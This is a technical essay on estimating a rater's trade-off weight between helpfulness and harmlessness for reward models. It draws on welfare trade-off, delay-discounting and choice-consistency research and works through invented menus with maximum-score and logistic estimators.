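A menu needs many choices to measure a ratio precisely. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025) calculate in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* that locating a ratio to within 0.1 takes 49 pairwise choices if it could lie anywhere between −2 and 3. The halving procedure would need six, but it could not recover from a mistaken choice. Their alternative, the Lambda Slider, takes a single response.

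Alice first chooses either $5 for herself and nothing for Bob, or nothing for herself and $10 for Bob. Her choice shows whether her ratio for Bob is above or below 0.5. Adding a third option, $5 for each of them, makes her choice more informative. She should take the first option if her ratio is below 0, the second if it is above 1, and the third if it is in between. More options divide the scale more finely, as long as each is best for some ratio. With enough options, the menu becomes a smooth curve that Alice can move along with a slider.

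The same design works for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose an invented slider has positions x from 0 to 2, and the response at each position has

h = 80 − 10x² and s = 40 + 20x

| Slider position (x) | h | s | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 50 | 127.5 | 152.5 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 | **130** | 160 |
| 1.5 | 57.5 | 70 | 127.5 | **162.5** |
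| 2 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |

Moving the slider to the right adds harmlessness at a steady rate but costs more and more helpfulness. At position x, one more point of harmlessness costs x points of helpfulness. A rater should keep moving to the right while this price is below w, and stop when the two are equal. The algebra confirms it, because the value of the response at position x is

V = −10(x − w)² + 10w² + 40w + 80

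Only the first term depends on x, and it is highest when x = w. The slider's position is therefore the trade-off weight.

Qi and colleagues tested the Lambda Slider in three online experiments. In the first, 30 participants named ten people they knew, from family members to adversaries, and used the slider twice for each. The two responses correlated at 0.86. An established measure that needs six responses was more reliable, at 0.95, but Qi and colleagues estimate that the average of three slider responses would be about as reliable. The two measures correlated at 0.87.

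These correlations are high partly because people feel so differently about their relatives and their adversaries. The size of the error matters more for estimating w. The spread of the responses (a standard deviation of 1.11) and the correlation between repeats imply a typical error of about 0.4 for a single response, so someone whose ratio is 1.3 could easily get a score of 0.9 or 1.7. Averaging three responses would reduce the typical error to about 0.24. The shape of the slider may contribute to the error, since stopping 0.3 away from w on the invented slider loses less than one point of value.

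The second experiment tested whether people simply chose a place on the slider that felt fairly kind or fairly mean. The researchers moved the range of ratios up or down by 0.75 without changing how the slider looked, so people who picked a place by feel would have stopped at the same spot each time. The 16 participants mostly moved towards the spot that matched their earlier ratio, though not all the way. In the third experiment, 76 people also divided $2 between themselves and a fund for victims of a wildfire. Their slider response for one of the victims correlated with their donation at 0.45, so it partly predicted real behaviour but left most of the variation unexplained.

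The third experiment also showed a large bias toward equal payoffs. Many people stop the slider where the two amounts match, whatever their trade-off ratio. The average position was 1.04 when the participant always received more than the other person and 0.08 when the other person always received more. Qi and colleagues correct for this by using sliders with different starting amounts and estimating the preference for equality separately. If someone stops at 1 on the first kind of slider and at 0 on the second, the equations give a ratio of one-third and an equally strong dislike of inequality. Choices from a rater who prefers responses with similar scores for helpfulness and harmlessness would need the same correction.

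An analyst who replaces a menu with one slider response also loses the evidence of inconsistency, because any single position is consistent with some weight. The rater in the invented example might stop at 0.9 or at 1.3, and the analyst couldn't tell from either response that the same rater had chosen in cycles. Repeating the slider would show how much the answers vary, but would reveal less about why. Qi and colleagues did not record how people moved the slider before settling on a position, and suggest that later studies should. A rater who moves back and forth over a wide stretch is probably unsure. A slider also needs a continuous series of options, which is a practical obstacle for reward models because such a series is easy to produce with labelled scores but hard to produce with written answers.

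### The pull of the middle row

In *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) measured how far 550 people's answers drifted towards the middle of a list. Each screen of the experiment showed a fixed gamble and seven alternatives. One gamble paid $100 with a 10% chance and otherwise $50, and its alternatives were sure amounts from $57.00 down to $53.60. Five groups saw the same gambles and the same top and bottom alternatives, but the researchers shifted the values of the five in between towards one end or the other.

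Among other quantities, they estimated loss aversion, the weight people give to a loss relative to an equal gain. It should not depend on the rows between the ends of a list, but a standard analysis put it at 1.75 in one group and 1.06 in another. The first figure suggests that people give losses much more weight than equal gains, and the second that they weigh the two almost equally.

Beauchamp and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term for the position of the row. In their model, a person picks the alternative in row i when

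(value of the alternative − value of the fixed gamble) / σ + cᵢ > random error

where σ sets how much values matter relative to error. The term cᵢ turned out to be positive in the top rows, where it favours the alternative, and negative in the bottom rows, where it favours the gamble. Both push the switch point towards the middle. In the first and last rows the effect was worth between 17% and 23% of the value of the gamble. With this term in the model, the estimates were similar in all five groups, and loss aversion was 1.31 overall. A slight trend across the groups remained, so the correction may not be complete.

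The correction works only if the middle rows of different lists correspond to different preferences, so recording which list each person saw would not be enough. The two invented menus don't meet this condition, because both run from 0.2 to 2.0 with a midpoint of 1.1. A rater with no clear preference who drifted to the middle would get a weight of about 1.1 from each, and the agreement would look like evidence of a stable w. An analyst could fix this by keeping the ends of Menu 2 and moving its middle rows down to around 0.6. If the switch point also fell, row position would partly explain where raters switch.

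The experiment may overstate the problem for other menus. Its software filled in the remaining rows once a person marked where they switched, so nobody could switch twice. Beauchamp and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn people to the middle. They also ask whether shuffling the rows would be better, though this would make the task harder. Gross and colleagues did shuffle their questions, and between 14% and 27% of participants switched more than once. For estimating w, some visible inconsistency is better than a bias that can't be detected in the answers, because an analyst can measure the inconsistency and allow for it.

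### The amounts on show

The other options on a screen can also change how people trade off two attributes. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, asked people to consider purchases that differed in price and travel time to the shop. On each screen, the first two purchases set the range of prices and times, and the last two were the same whatever the range. When people rated purchases one at a time on a nine-point scale, they favoured the cheaper of the last two by 0.30 points if prices on the screen varied little, but the closer one by 0.34 points if prices varied a lot. When they compared the purchases in pairs, the range had no significant effect.

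This evidence favours pairwise choices over ratings. Baron suggests that people who have given a very cheap item a high rating feel obliged to rate the next item lower, whereas people comparing two items attend only to those two. The evidence doesn't show that menus avoid this effect, however, because a menu displays all its amounts together. Showing one row at a time would be closer to Baron's pairs.

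Another experiment by Baron used matching, in which people name the amount that would make two options equal. Some questions asked how much more people would pay for a CD player or a television at a closer shop. Others asked how long they would travel to get a lower price. Each answer implies a value for an hour of time:

| Question | CD player | Television |
|---|---|---|
| How much would you pay to save an hour? | $15.68 | $29.44 |
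| How much would you pay to save half an hour? | $21.63 | $38.86 |
| How far would you travel to save $10 (CD player) or $30 (television)? | $30.52 | $60.84 |
| How far would you travel to save $20 (CD player) or $60 (television)? | $39.56 | $76.02 |

An hour should be worth the same in every cell, but the highest figure is nearly five times the lowest. The televisions cost three times as much as the CD players, and this almost doubled the implied value of an hour in every row. People seem to judge a saving as a proportion of the price. They also paid too little extra to save more time, about $16 for an hour compared with about $11 for half an hour.

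The value people put on an hour also depended on whether they answered in dollars or in minutes. For the CD player, an hour was worth $16 to $22 when they named a price and $31 to $40 when they named a travel time. (Baron's summary gives the opposite direction, but these figures follow from his list of questions.) If raters behaved the same way, asking how many helpfulness points would make up for losing 10 harmlessness points would produce a different w from asking the reverse. The analyst could ask both questions and report the difference.

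Matching is quick, and like the slider it gives a single number, which leaves no room for inconsistent answers. A compromise is to use a coarse menu first and then a finer one around the switch point, as Tversky and Kahneman did in a 1992 experiment on gambles. Beauchamp and colleagues avoided this because people who are paid for their choices could gain by changing their early answers to get better offers later. Raters paid at a flat rate have no such incentive, but as in the halving procedure, an early answer limits the later ones. If the finer menu were built around the invented rater's first switch in Menu 1, it would cover amounts between 6 and 8 and could never give a weight of 1.3.

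### Asking people to resolve their own contradictions

Baron's preferred remedy is to show people where their answers conflict and let them decide what to change. He tested it on judgements about illness with 63 people. Each person first judged how bad a milder condition was compared with a discounted version of it, such as a 50% chance of the condition. They then compared the full condition with a more serious one, and finally the discounted version with the more serious one. The third answer should equal the product of the first two, so if those are both one half, it should be one quarter. When it didn't, buttons appeared that let people raise or lower any of the three answers until the answers were consistent.

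At first the third answer was about 6% too high on average, because people did not reduce it enough for the lower probability or shorter duration. After the adjustment, the discounted condition counted for almost exactly half as much as the full one, as it should. Requiring consistency would have pushed answers this way to some extent anyway, but people changed the third answer more when the correction was downward than when it was upward, which suggests that they agreed with the downward correction on reflection.

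The software could show the rater two rows from Menu 1, the one where they accepted 8 helpfulness points and the one where they turned down 10, and ask which answer to change. A rater who misclicked would correct the mistake. A rater who sees nothing wrong with either answer may be following a rule that no single w describes. The analyst should keep the original answers, because the corrected menus will all look consistent and won't show how much error there was.

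## Choosing the ratio that agrees with the most choices

If the rater is no longer available to revise their choices, the analyst can look for the w that predicts the most choices correctly. The consistency score of w is the share of the rater's choices that it predicts correctly.

The analyst doesn't have to try every number. Two values of w predict different choices only when a tested threshold lies between them, so all the values between two neighbouring thresholds have the same score. A menu with ten thresholds has only 11 intervals to check:

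1. List the intervals between neighbouring thresholds, including the open-ended ones below the lowest threshold and above the highest.
2. For each interval, count the choices that a w inside it predicts. The rater should pick harmlessness at every threshold below w and helpfulness at every threshold above it.
3. Keep the interval with the highest count.
4. If several intervals tie, apply a rule chosen before looking at the data.

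For the invented rater's two menus, the counts are:

| Interval for w | Menu 1 (of 10) | Menu 2 (of 10) | Both (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.6 to 1.8 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 1.8 to 2.0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
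| above 2.0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In Menu 1, a w between 1.2 and 1.4 predicts every choice except one, where the rater took 8 helpfulness points over 10 harmlessness points. In Menu 2, that interval ties with 0.8 to 1.0. If w is between 0.8 and 1.0, the rater's mistake was turning down 24 helpfulness points, and if it is between 1.2 and 1.4, the mistake was accepting 20. Pooling the menus breaks the tie, because 1.2 to 1.4 predicts 18 of the 20 choices and no other interval predicts more than 16. Taking the midpoint gives an estimate of 1.3 for w.

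Although the best interval agrees with 18 of the 20 choices, one different answer could make the range of best estimates four times as wide. If the rater had accepted 12 helpfulness points in Menu 1 instead of turning them down, all four intervals between 0.6 and 1.4 would tie at 17. Within a single menu, the best interval can never agree with more than one choice more than its neighbours do, because moving w past a threshold changes only one prediction. The analyst should therefore look at the whole column of counts.

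### From impatience to welfare

The method comes from research on delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less when it comes later. Kirby and Maraković used it in 1996 to score choices between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. Kirby, Petry and Bickel developed a 27-question version for *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999). In that study, 56 people addicted to heroin had discount rates twice as high, on average, as those of 60 people who did not use drugs.

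The scoring assumes that an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A / (1 + kD) now, where k is the person's discount rate. CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, a manual page for clinical testing software, shows that each question has a rate at which the two options are worth the same:

k = (later amount − immediate amount) / (immediate amount × D)

For a choice between $20 now and $30 in ten days, the two options are equally attractive at k = 10 / (20 × 10) = 0.05. A person's k is below 0.05 if they wait for the $30 and above it if they take the $20. This makes 0.05 a threshold like the one in a menu of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the analyst looks for the k that predicts the most choices. When several values tie, Kirby's rule is to use their geometric mean (for two values, the square root of their product).

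R-universe's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, a guide to another scoring program, explains that the geometric mean is conventional because a few people have very high discount rates. The geometric mean also suits a trade-off weight because the result doesn't depend on which attribute the analyst puts on top of the ratio. In Menu 2, the midpoints of the tied intervals are 0.9 and 1.3, and their ordinary average is 1.1. In harmlessness points per helpfulness point, the same two weights are 1.11 and 0.77. Their average is 0.94, which converts back to a w of 1.06. The geometric mean gives a w of 1.08 either way.

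A larger problem is that the tie rule produces a weight that fits worse than either candidate, whichever kind of average it uses. Both 1.08 and 1.1 lie between 1.0 and 1.2, an interval that predicts only eight of the choices in Menu 2, while each of the tied intervals predicts nine. An analyst who has only Menu 2 would do better to report both tied intervals.

Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues (2023) applied Kirby's method to the welfare trade-off task in *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others*. They studied students in the United States and Argentina, and two groups in the Amazon who live by foraging and small-scale farming, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Tsimane of Bolivia. The students completed a 60-choice version with hypothetical money twice, once about a close friend and once about an acquaintance.

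Delton and colleagues found the best switch point for each of the six anchors, averaged any ties, and then averaged the six results. For the invented rater, this procedure would give 1.3 for Menu 1 and 1.1 for Menu 2, which average to a final weight of 1.2. Pooling the choices gives 1.3. Pooling makes better use of the data if the rater has the same w in both menus, but separate estimates are more useful if w changes with the size of the gains.

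Delton and colleagues found strong evidence of consistent choices in all four societies. They argue that this consistency comes from a precise ratio that the mind computes for each person. But someone who always keeps the money would also be perfectly consistent, as would someone who gives it up whenever the other person would get more. Delton and colleagues reply that simple rules like these would make people's switch points cluster at a few values, and they did not find that pattern. The spread of switch points is therefore better evidence for their theory than the consistency score.

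### What a random rater would score

Someone who tosses a coin for every row will usually score well above 50%, because the analyst picks the best of 11 intervals after seeing the answers. Delton and colleagues worked through all 1,024 ways of answering ten questions and found that a random rater's best score would average 71%. Eleven of the 1,024 are perfectly consistent, one for each possible switch point including the two where the person never switches, so a random rater has a 1.1% chance of a perfect menu. The same count gives the chance of every other score:

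| Best score on a ten-row menu | Sets of answers | Chance for a random rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 9 | 81 | 7.9% |
| 8 | 245 | 23.9% |
| 7 | 375 | 36.6% |
| 6 | 270 | 26.4% |
| 5 | 42 | 4.1% |

A score of 9 out of 10 is therefore weak evidence that a rater was paying attention, since about one in 11 raters answering at random would do at least as well. The invented rater's pooled result is much better evidence, because random answers to both menus have less than a 1 in 450 chance of agreeing with a single w on 18 or more of the 20 choices.

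These odds matter when an analyst uses the score to exclude people. *kirby consistency*, a page of documentation for scoring software, repeats a suggestion that a score below 0.75 may be a sign of inattention. At most 3% of random respondents would reach that score on the 27-question version, which asks three questions at each of nine discount rates, but a third of them would on a single ten-row menu. The analyst should therefore recalculate the odds for each design rather than reuse a cutoff from another questionnaire. Averaging over several menus also helps, because a random rater's average over six ten-row menus would usually fall between 63% and 79%.

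Random raters who pass the cutoff also distort the group's average weight. Their answers favour neither end of the menu, so their estimates average 1.1, the middle of the range from 0.2 to 2.0. If the other raters' weights average 1.8 and one rater in five answers at random, the group average will be about 1.66.

### Setting aside as few choices as possible

The w that agrees with the most choices is also the w that leaves the fewest choices to discard. Economists apply this idea without assuming any formula for value. The Houtman-Maks score, introduced in 1985, is the smallest number of choices an analyst must remove so that some ranking of the options explains all the rest.

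In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) used this method to study 138 people who chose from 50 menus. Each menu had two to four options out of a set of six, and each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. He had to remove between 0 and 28 choices per person, with an average of 10.8, or 22% of the total. He also simulated 10,000 people who chose at random, and had to remove at least 25 choices from each. He counted 100 of the 138 participants as close to consistent because they needed no more than 15 removals. He chose that cutoff himself, but it is well below the minimum for the random choosers.

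Gerasimou also let people choose more than one option when they liked several equally. They chose both options in 16% of the menus that offered two. If he had made them pick one, they might have picked at random, and an analyst would have counted some of those picks as errors. A rater with a w of 1.3 who must choose between 13 helpfulness points and 10 harmlessness points also values both options equally. An "equally good" button would let the analyst separate ties from mistakes, and the ties would show roughly where w lies.

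For the invented rater, the Houtman-Maks score is 2 if the analyst also assumes that more of either attribute is better, which matches the number of choices that a w of 1.3 fails to predict. But ranking the options doesn't resolve the tie in Menu 2. Whatever the rater chose in Menu 1, 20 harmlessness points could be worth between 16 and 20 helpfulness points or between 24 and 28. The tie breaks only if the analyst assumes that each harmlessness point is worth the same in both menus.

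Comparing the two measures helps check that assumption. A careless rater will score low on both. If a rater chooses carefully but has no fixed w, few of their choices will have to be removed when any ranking is allowed, but many more will have to be removed when every choice must fit V = h + w·s.

### Rankings that reverse the fewest choices

When an analyst has only the rater's choices between whole responses, with no scores for their attributes, the equivalent method is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. Its two versions differ when the rater answers each question several times. A Slater ranking contradicts the fewest majority choices, and a Kemeny ranking contradicts the fewest individual answers.

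Suppose a rater compares each pair among A, B and C ten times. They pick A over B nine times, B over C nine times, and C over A six times. The majority choices form a cycle, and reversing any one of them breaks it, so three Slater rankings tie. The Kemeny method breaks the tie by counting the individual answers each ranking goes against. The ranking A, B, C goes against 8 of the 30 answers (one, one and six), while B, C, A and C, A, B each go against 14. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C, which overrides the majority choice of C over A, where the rater was much less sure than on the other two pairs.

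Finding the best ranking is slow when there are many options. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, describes a program that compares a set of preferences with every possible ranking and keeps the rankings that need the fewest changes to those preferences. Seven options have 5,040 rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million. The program often found several equally good rankings, and in a random sample of preferences, the average number of these ties grew with the number of options.

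The search is much easier with only one trade-off weight. Twenty choices with different thresholds leave only 21 intervals to check. With a third attribute, such as length, there are two weights to find, and each choice corresponds to a line across the plane of possible weight pairs. Twenty lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions, which a computer can still check quickly. The number of regions rises steeply with each further attribute, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

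### Counting errors or weighing them

All these methods count small and large errors equally. Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index (2015) instead counts, for each choice, how many of the available options rank above the one the person picked. Picking the second-best of four options adds 1 to the total, and picking the worst adds 3. The analyst looks for the ranking with the lowest total. In a pairwise choice, at most one option can rank above the one picked, so if all the choices are pairwise, the swaps index gives the same answer as counting reversals.

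To weigh errors in the menus, the analyst needs a different measure, such as how much value the rater lost by choosing wrongly. If w is 1.3, then 10 harmlessness points are worth 13 helpfulness points, and a rater who takes 8 helpfulness points instead has lost 5. Adding up these losses over both menus gives:

| w | Choices it fails to predict | Total loss, in helpfulness points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
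| 1.1 | 4 | 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 5 + 6 = 11 |

The total is lowest, at 8, for any w from 1.0 to 1.2. Weighing the errors moves the estimate out of the interval that agreed with the most choices, because the four small mistakes implied by a w of 1.1 add up to less than the two fairly large ones implied by a w of 1.3.

Which estimate is better depends on the kind of mistakes the rater makes. Shubatt and Yang found that people err most when options are close in value, which makes four small mistakes more plausible than their number alone would imply. But if the mistakes are mostly misclicks, they are as likely on easy rows as on hard ones, and a misclick on an easy row adds a large loss that can pull the estimate towards that wrong answer. Counting limits the influence of any one answer. The statistical models in the next section estimate how the chance of an error depends on the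 gap in value, so the analyst doesn't have to decide this in advance.

### Keeping only the undisputed comparisons

A more cautious analyst might decline to say which of the conflicting choices were mistakes. Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, proposes a rule for inferring what is good for someone whose preferences contain cycles. It ranks x at least as high as y only if two conditions hold for every option z:

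- if the person likes z at least as much as x, they also like z at least as much as y;
- if the person likes y at least as much as z, they also like x at least as much as z.

In other words, no third option gives reason to doubt that x is at least as good as y. Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions. One is that the rule never ranks x above y unless the person preferred x or was indifferent, and another is that it keeps every preference that isn't part of a cycle. If a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the transitive core doesn't rank any of the three against each other. The cycle is symmetrical, so any reason for keeping one of the choices applies equally to the other two.

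In Menu 1, the core includes the rater's preference for 10 harmlessness points over 2, 4 or 6 helpfulness points, and for 14 or more helpfulness points over 10 harmlessness points. It leaves out the choices at 8, 10 and 12, so w could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4. In Menu 2, the same reasoning gives 0.8 to 1.4. This narrower range fits the undisputed choices in both menus and is three times as wide as the one from counting.

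The core also drops the assumption that 10 helpfulness points are better than 8, because this preference forms a cycle with the rater's choices at 8 and 10. Nishimura's rule does this because it assumes nothing about the options beyond the preferences themselves. He notes that someone with a specific model of the preferences can often infer more. An analyst of labelled scores has such a model and no reason to doubt that more helpfulness is better.

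Misclicks are a more serious problem for the core. Suppose a rater with a w of 1.3 answers every row of Menu 1 correctly except the first, where they accidentally take 2 helpfulness points over 10 harmlessness points. Counting still puts w between 1.2 and 1.4, which agrees with nine of the ten choices. The core drops the choices in rows one to six, so we learn only that w is below 1.4. Nishimura designed the core for accurately observed preferences, so it makes sense to repeat the questions and take majority answers before applying it.

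### Manski's maximum score estimator

Counting correct predictions may look like a rule of thumb, but statisticians have studied it as an estimator since Charles Manski introduced it in 1975. Write Δs for the extra harmlessness of one response and Δh for the extra helpfulness of the other. The rater picks the more harmless response when

w·Δs − Δh + ε > 0

where ε is a random error that can differ from one choice to the next. Manski's maximum score estimator is the set of weights that correctly predicts the most choices. With two attributes, and with the weight on helpfulness fixed at 1, only w is left to estimate, and the estimator is exactly the w with the highest consistency score.

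The method assumes that the median of ε is zero for every pair of responses, so the error is as likely to favour one side as the other, and the rater picks the response worth more to them at least half the time. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution, and some pairs can be much harder than others. A rater might choose correctly 95% of the time between short answers and 60% of the time between long ones. The analyst doesn't need to know either figure or which answers the rater found hard. A simple Bradley-Terry model assumes that equal differences in value lead to equally reliable choices, so its estimate of w could be wrong if difficulty is related to the trade-offs on offer.

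If a rater consistently leans towards one side, this violates the assumption, and more data will not remove the bias. Suppose a cautious rater adds 4 helpfulness points to the value of whichever response is more harmless. This raises the apparent w by 0.4 in Menu 1, where the harmlessness gain is 10 points, but by only 0.2 in Menu 2, where the gain is 20 points. An analyst with enough answers could detect the lean by comparing the menus, but a w that really falls as the gains grow would produce much the same pattern. The pull towards the middle row that Beauchamp and colleagues measured also violates the assumption.

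Because the maximum score estimator assumes so little, its error shrinks more slowly as choices are added. For most estimators, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so halving it takes four times as many choices and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The maximum score estimator's error shrinks with the cube root, so the same reductions take eight times and a thousand times as many.

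The true w and a value that is too high by a small amount d make different predictions only for choices whose thresholds lie between them. Out of n choices with thresholds spread along the scale, the number in that gap is proportional to n·d. The rater comes closest to guessing on these choices, so the true w predicts them better than chance by a margin proportional to d. Its expected lead in correct predictions is therefore proportional to n·d², while random variation in that lead is proportional to √(n·d). The lead exceeds this variation only when n·d² is larger than √(n·d), that is, when d is larger than about 1/∛n.

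The calculation also assumes that there are always more thresholds close to w. If the analyst repeats the same ten rows, extra answers will make it clearer which interval is best, but they can't narrow it. After a thousand repetitions, the invented rater's w could still be anywhere between 1.2 and 1.4. To narrow that range, the analyst would have to add rows at 1.25, 1.3 and 1.35, where the answers are least reliable.

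### Raters who never switch

A rater who picks harmlessness in every row of Menu 1 has a perfect score, but the best interval is everything above 2.0, so w could be 2.1 or 40. Kirby's rule would record the most extreme value tested, 2.0. Delton and colleagues would extend the menu's spacing by one step and record 2.1. Both rules are conventions for filling in a missing number, and averaging either value with other raters' weights would understate how much the group cares about harmlessness. The median weight is safer because it stays the same whether this rater's w is 2.1 or 40, as long as more than half of the group switched at a lower threshold.

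Delton and colleagues also repeated their main analyses without the people who never switched, because some of them might not have understood the task or paid attention. Doing the same for a reward model could exclude the raters who care most about avoiding harm. It would be better to find out why they didn't switch. Rows with thresholds of 5, 10 and 50 would show whether a rater has a high w or wouldn't give up harmlessness for any amount of helpfulness. A row in which the more helpful response is also the more harmless one would catch a rater who clicks the same side every time.

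### Raters with two weights

Suppose a rater has a w of 0.5 for the small gains in Menu 1 and 1.5 for the larger gains in Menu 2. Each menu has a perfect score when analyzed separately. When the analyst pools them, every interval from 0.4 to 1.6 predicts 15 of the 20 choices, and the average of the tied midpoints is 1.0. The rater never used that weight, and it predicts their choices no better than 0.5 or 1.5. The long run of tied intervals is a warning about the pooled estimate, and the perfect separate scores show that carelessness isn't the cause. The Houtman-Maks score would be zero, because a ranking of the options can explain all 20 choices.

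The pattern is different if the rater's weight varies at random within each menu. Suppose it is 1.5 on 60% of questions and 0.5 on the other 40%. With enough repetitions, harmlessness will win a majority at every threshold up to 1.4, so the best interval will be 1.4 to 1.6. If the proportions are reversed, the best interval will be 0.4 to 0.6. The estimate falls by 1, although the rater's average weight falls only from 1.1 to 0.9. In each case, counting recovers the more common weight. The only sign of the other weight is a lower score, which random errors could explain equally well.

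### Questions that are too easy

If the analyst had left out the rows at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the invented rater's score would have risen from 18 out of 20 to 14 out of 14, with no change in the rater's preferences. But the range for w would have widened from 1.2–1.4 to 0.6–1.4. The rater struggled at those three thresholds, which are also the only ones where a w of 0.7 and a w of 1.3 predict different choices.

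A high consistency score can therefore come from a reliable rater or from easy questions. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, and a developer who recruits raters or chooses questions to maximize the score will tend to get less precise weights. The widths of the best interval and of any others that agree with only one or two fewer choices are a better guide to how much the analyst has learned about w.

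## Estimating the ratio with a model of error

One way to estimate w is to give each choice a probability that depends on how far the offered trade is from w, and then find the w that makes the rater's actual choices most probable. Counting correct predictions, by contrast, treats a mistake on an easy row the same as one on a hard row.

### Why the noise cancels

As in Manski's method, the rater weighs Δh extra helpfulness points against Δs extra harmlessness points and makes random errors. If the errors follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), then

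P(more helpful) = logistic((Δh − w·Δs) / σ)

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and σ measures how noisy the rater's choices are. This is the Bradley-Terry model with V/σ as the score.

The analyst knows neither w nor σ. A logistic regression of the choices on the two differences estimates one coefficient for each attribute:

P(more helpful) = logistic(b_h·Δh − b_s·Δs), with b_h = 1/σ and b_s = w/σ

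The noise divides both coefficients, so it cancels in their ratio, leaving b_s / b_h = w. The table shows two invented raters with the same w of 1.3, one four times as noisy as the other.

| | Careful rater (σ = 5) | Noisy rater (σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on helpfulness | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Coefficient on harmlessness | 0.260 | 0.065 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Chance of picking 20 helpfulness points over 10 harmlessness points | 80% | 59% |

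Economists estimate willingness to pay the same way, dividing by the coefficient on price. The method works badly when the divisor is close to zero. If the noisy rater's coefficient on helpfulness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09, w could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.5, even if the other coefficient were known exactly.

Not every ratio from a Bradley-Terry model has this property. *UtilityBench* (2026), which measures the usefulness of language models when some errors are worse than others, fits a score η to each test question from comparisons between questions. It then uses exp(η₁ − η₂) as the ratio of the penalties for errors on two questions. In the Bradley-Terry model, this quantity is also the odds of picking one question over the other, so if judges pick one question nine times out of ten, its penalty is nine times as large. If the judges became half as noisy, the gap between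 the scores would double and the ratio would rise from 9 to 81, even though the questions hadn't changed. Using exponentiated scores as trade-off weights would confuse how much raters care about something with how reliably they choose it. The comparisons also don't supply a unit, so *UtilityBench* sets the penalty for an error on the median question to 2, twice the value of a correct answer.

### Fitting the two menus

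For the invented rater's menus, let x be the gain in helpfulness and a the fixed gain in harmlessness, so that x/a is the threshold of the row. The model is

P(H) = logistic(β(x/a − w))

where β measures how sharply the rater's choices change around w. This version assumes that the rater is equally reliable at the same threshold in both menus, as Shubatt and Yang's theory implies. In the version with a constant σ, β equals a/σ and is twice as large in Menu 2.

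At the best fit, the model must predict as many H choices as the rater made, 10 out of 20. The thresholds run from 0.2 to 2.0 and are symmetric about 1.1. If w is 1.1, each row with a threshold below 1.1 can be paired with a row equally far above it, and the two probabilities of H add up to 1. The model then predicts 10 H choices whatever β is, so the estimate of w is 1.1. The predicted sum of the thresholds in rows where the rater chooses H must also equal the actual sum, which gives a β of about 5.2. The version with a constant σ also gives a w of 1.1.

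| Threshold | Predicted chance of H | H choices made (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 1 |
| 1.2 | 63% | 0 |
| 1.4 | 83% | 2 |
| 1.6 | 93% | 2 |
| 1.8 | 97% | 2 |
| 2.0 | 99% | 2 |

The consistency method put w between 1.2 and 1.4. The logistic fit gives a lower estimate because, like adding up losses, it penalises each error in proportion to its distance from w. A wrong choice at distance d lowers the log-likelihood by βd more than the right choice would. A w of 1.3 implies two errors whose distances add up to 0.8, while a w of 1.1 implies four errors whose distances add up to only 0.6.

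The evidence for 1.1 over 1.3 is weak. With the best β for each, the rater's choices are only about 2.5 times as probable at w = 1.1 as at w = 1.3. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.14, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.4 and includes every value the consistency method suggested. Halving the standard error would take about 80 choices instead of 20. The interval is one of the main reasons to use a model of error, since a count doesn't directly measure the estimate's uncertainty.

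The logistic fit is vulnerable to misclicks. Take again the rater with a w of 1.3 whose only mistake in Menu 1 is a misclick on the first row. They have made five H choices out of ten, so by the symmetry argument the estimate falls to 1.1, while counting still gives 1.2 to 1.4. A common remedy is to add a lapse rate λ, the chance that the rater answers at random without considering the options:

P(H) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)·logistic(β(x/a − w))

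With a λ of 4%, every choice has a probability of at least 2%, which limits how far a single absurd answer can move the estimate of w. Estimating λ requires some rows with obvious answers, just as separating errors from a changing w required them.

If a rater is perfectly consistent, switching only once, between 1.2 and 1.4, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, and in the limit any w between those thresholds fits equally well. Software may then report an enormous β or fail to finish. Pooling this rater's data with other people's, or assuming in advance that very large values of β are unlikely, gives a finite estimate of β, but the rater's own choices still only place w between 1.2 and 1.4.

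### Noise that differs between questions or people

The noise cancels only if the same σ divides both coefficients throughout the data. Suppose a rater's w is 1.1, but they find generous offers of helpfulness harder to judge, perhaps because the more helpful responses are long. They correctly pick harmlessness 92% of the time when the threshold is 0.3 below w, but correctly pick helpfulness only 65% of the time when it is 0.3 above w (a β of 8 below w and 2 above it). Over unlimited repetitions of a ten-row menu, they would choose helpfulness about 40% of the time instead of 50%. A logistic model with a single β can fit this lower rate only by raising w, so its estimate would converge to about 1.3.

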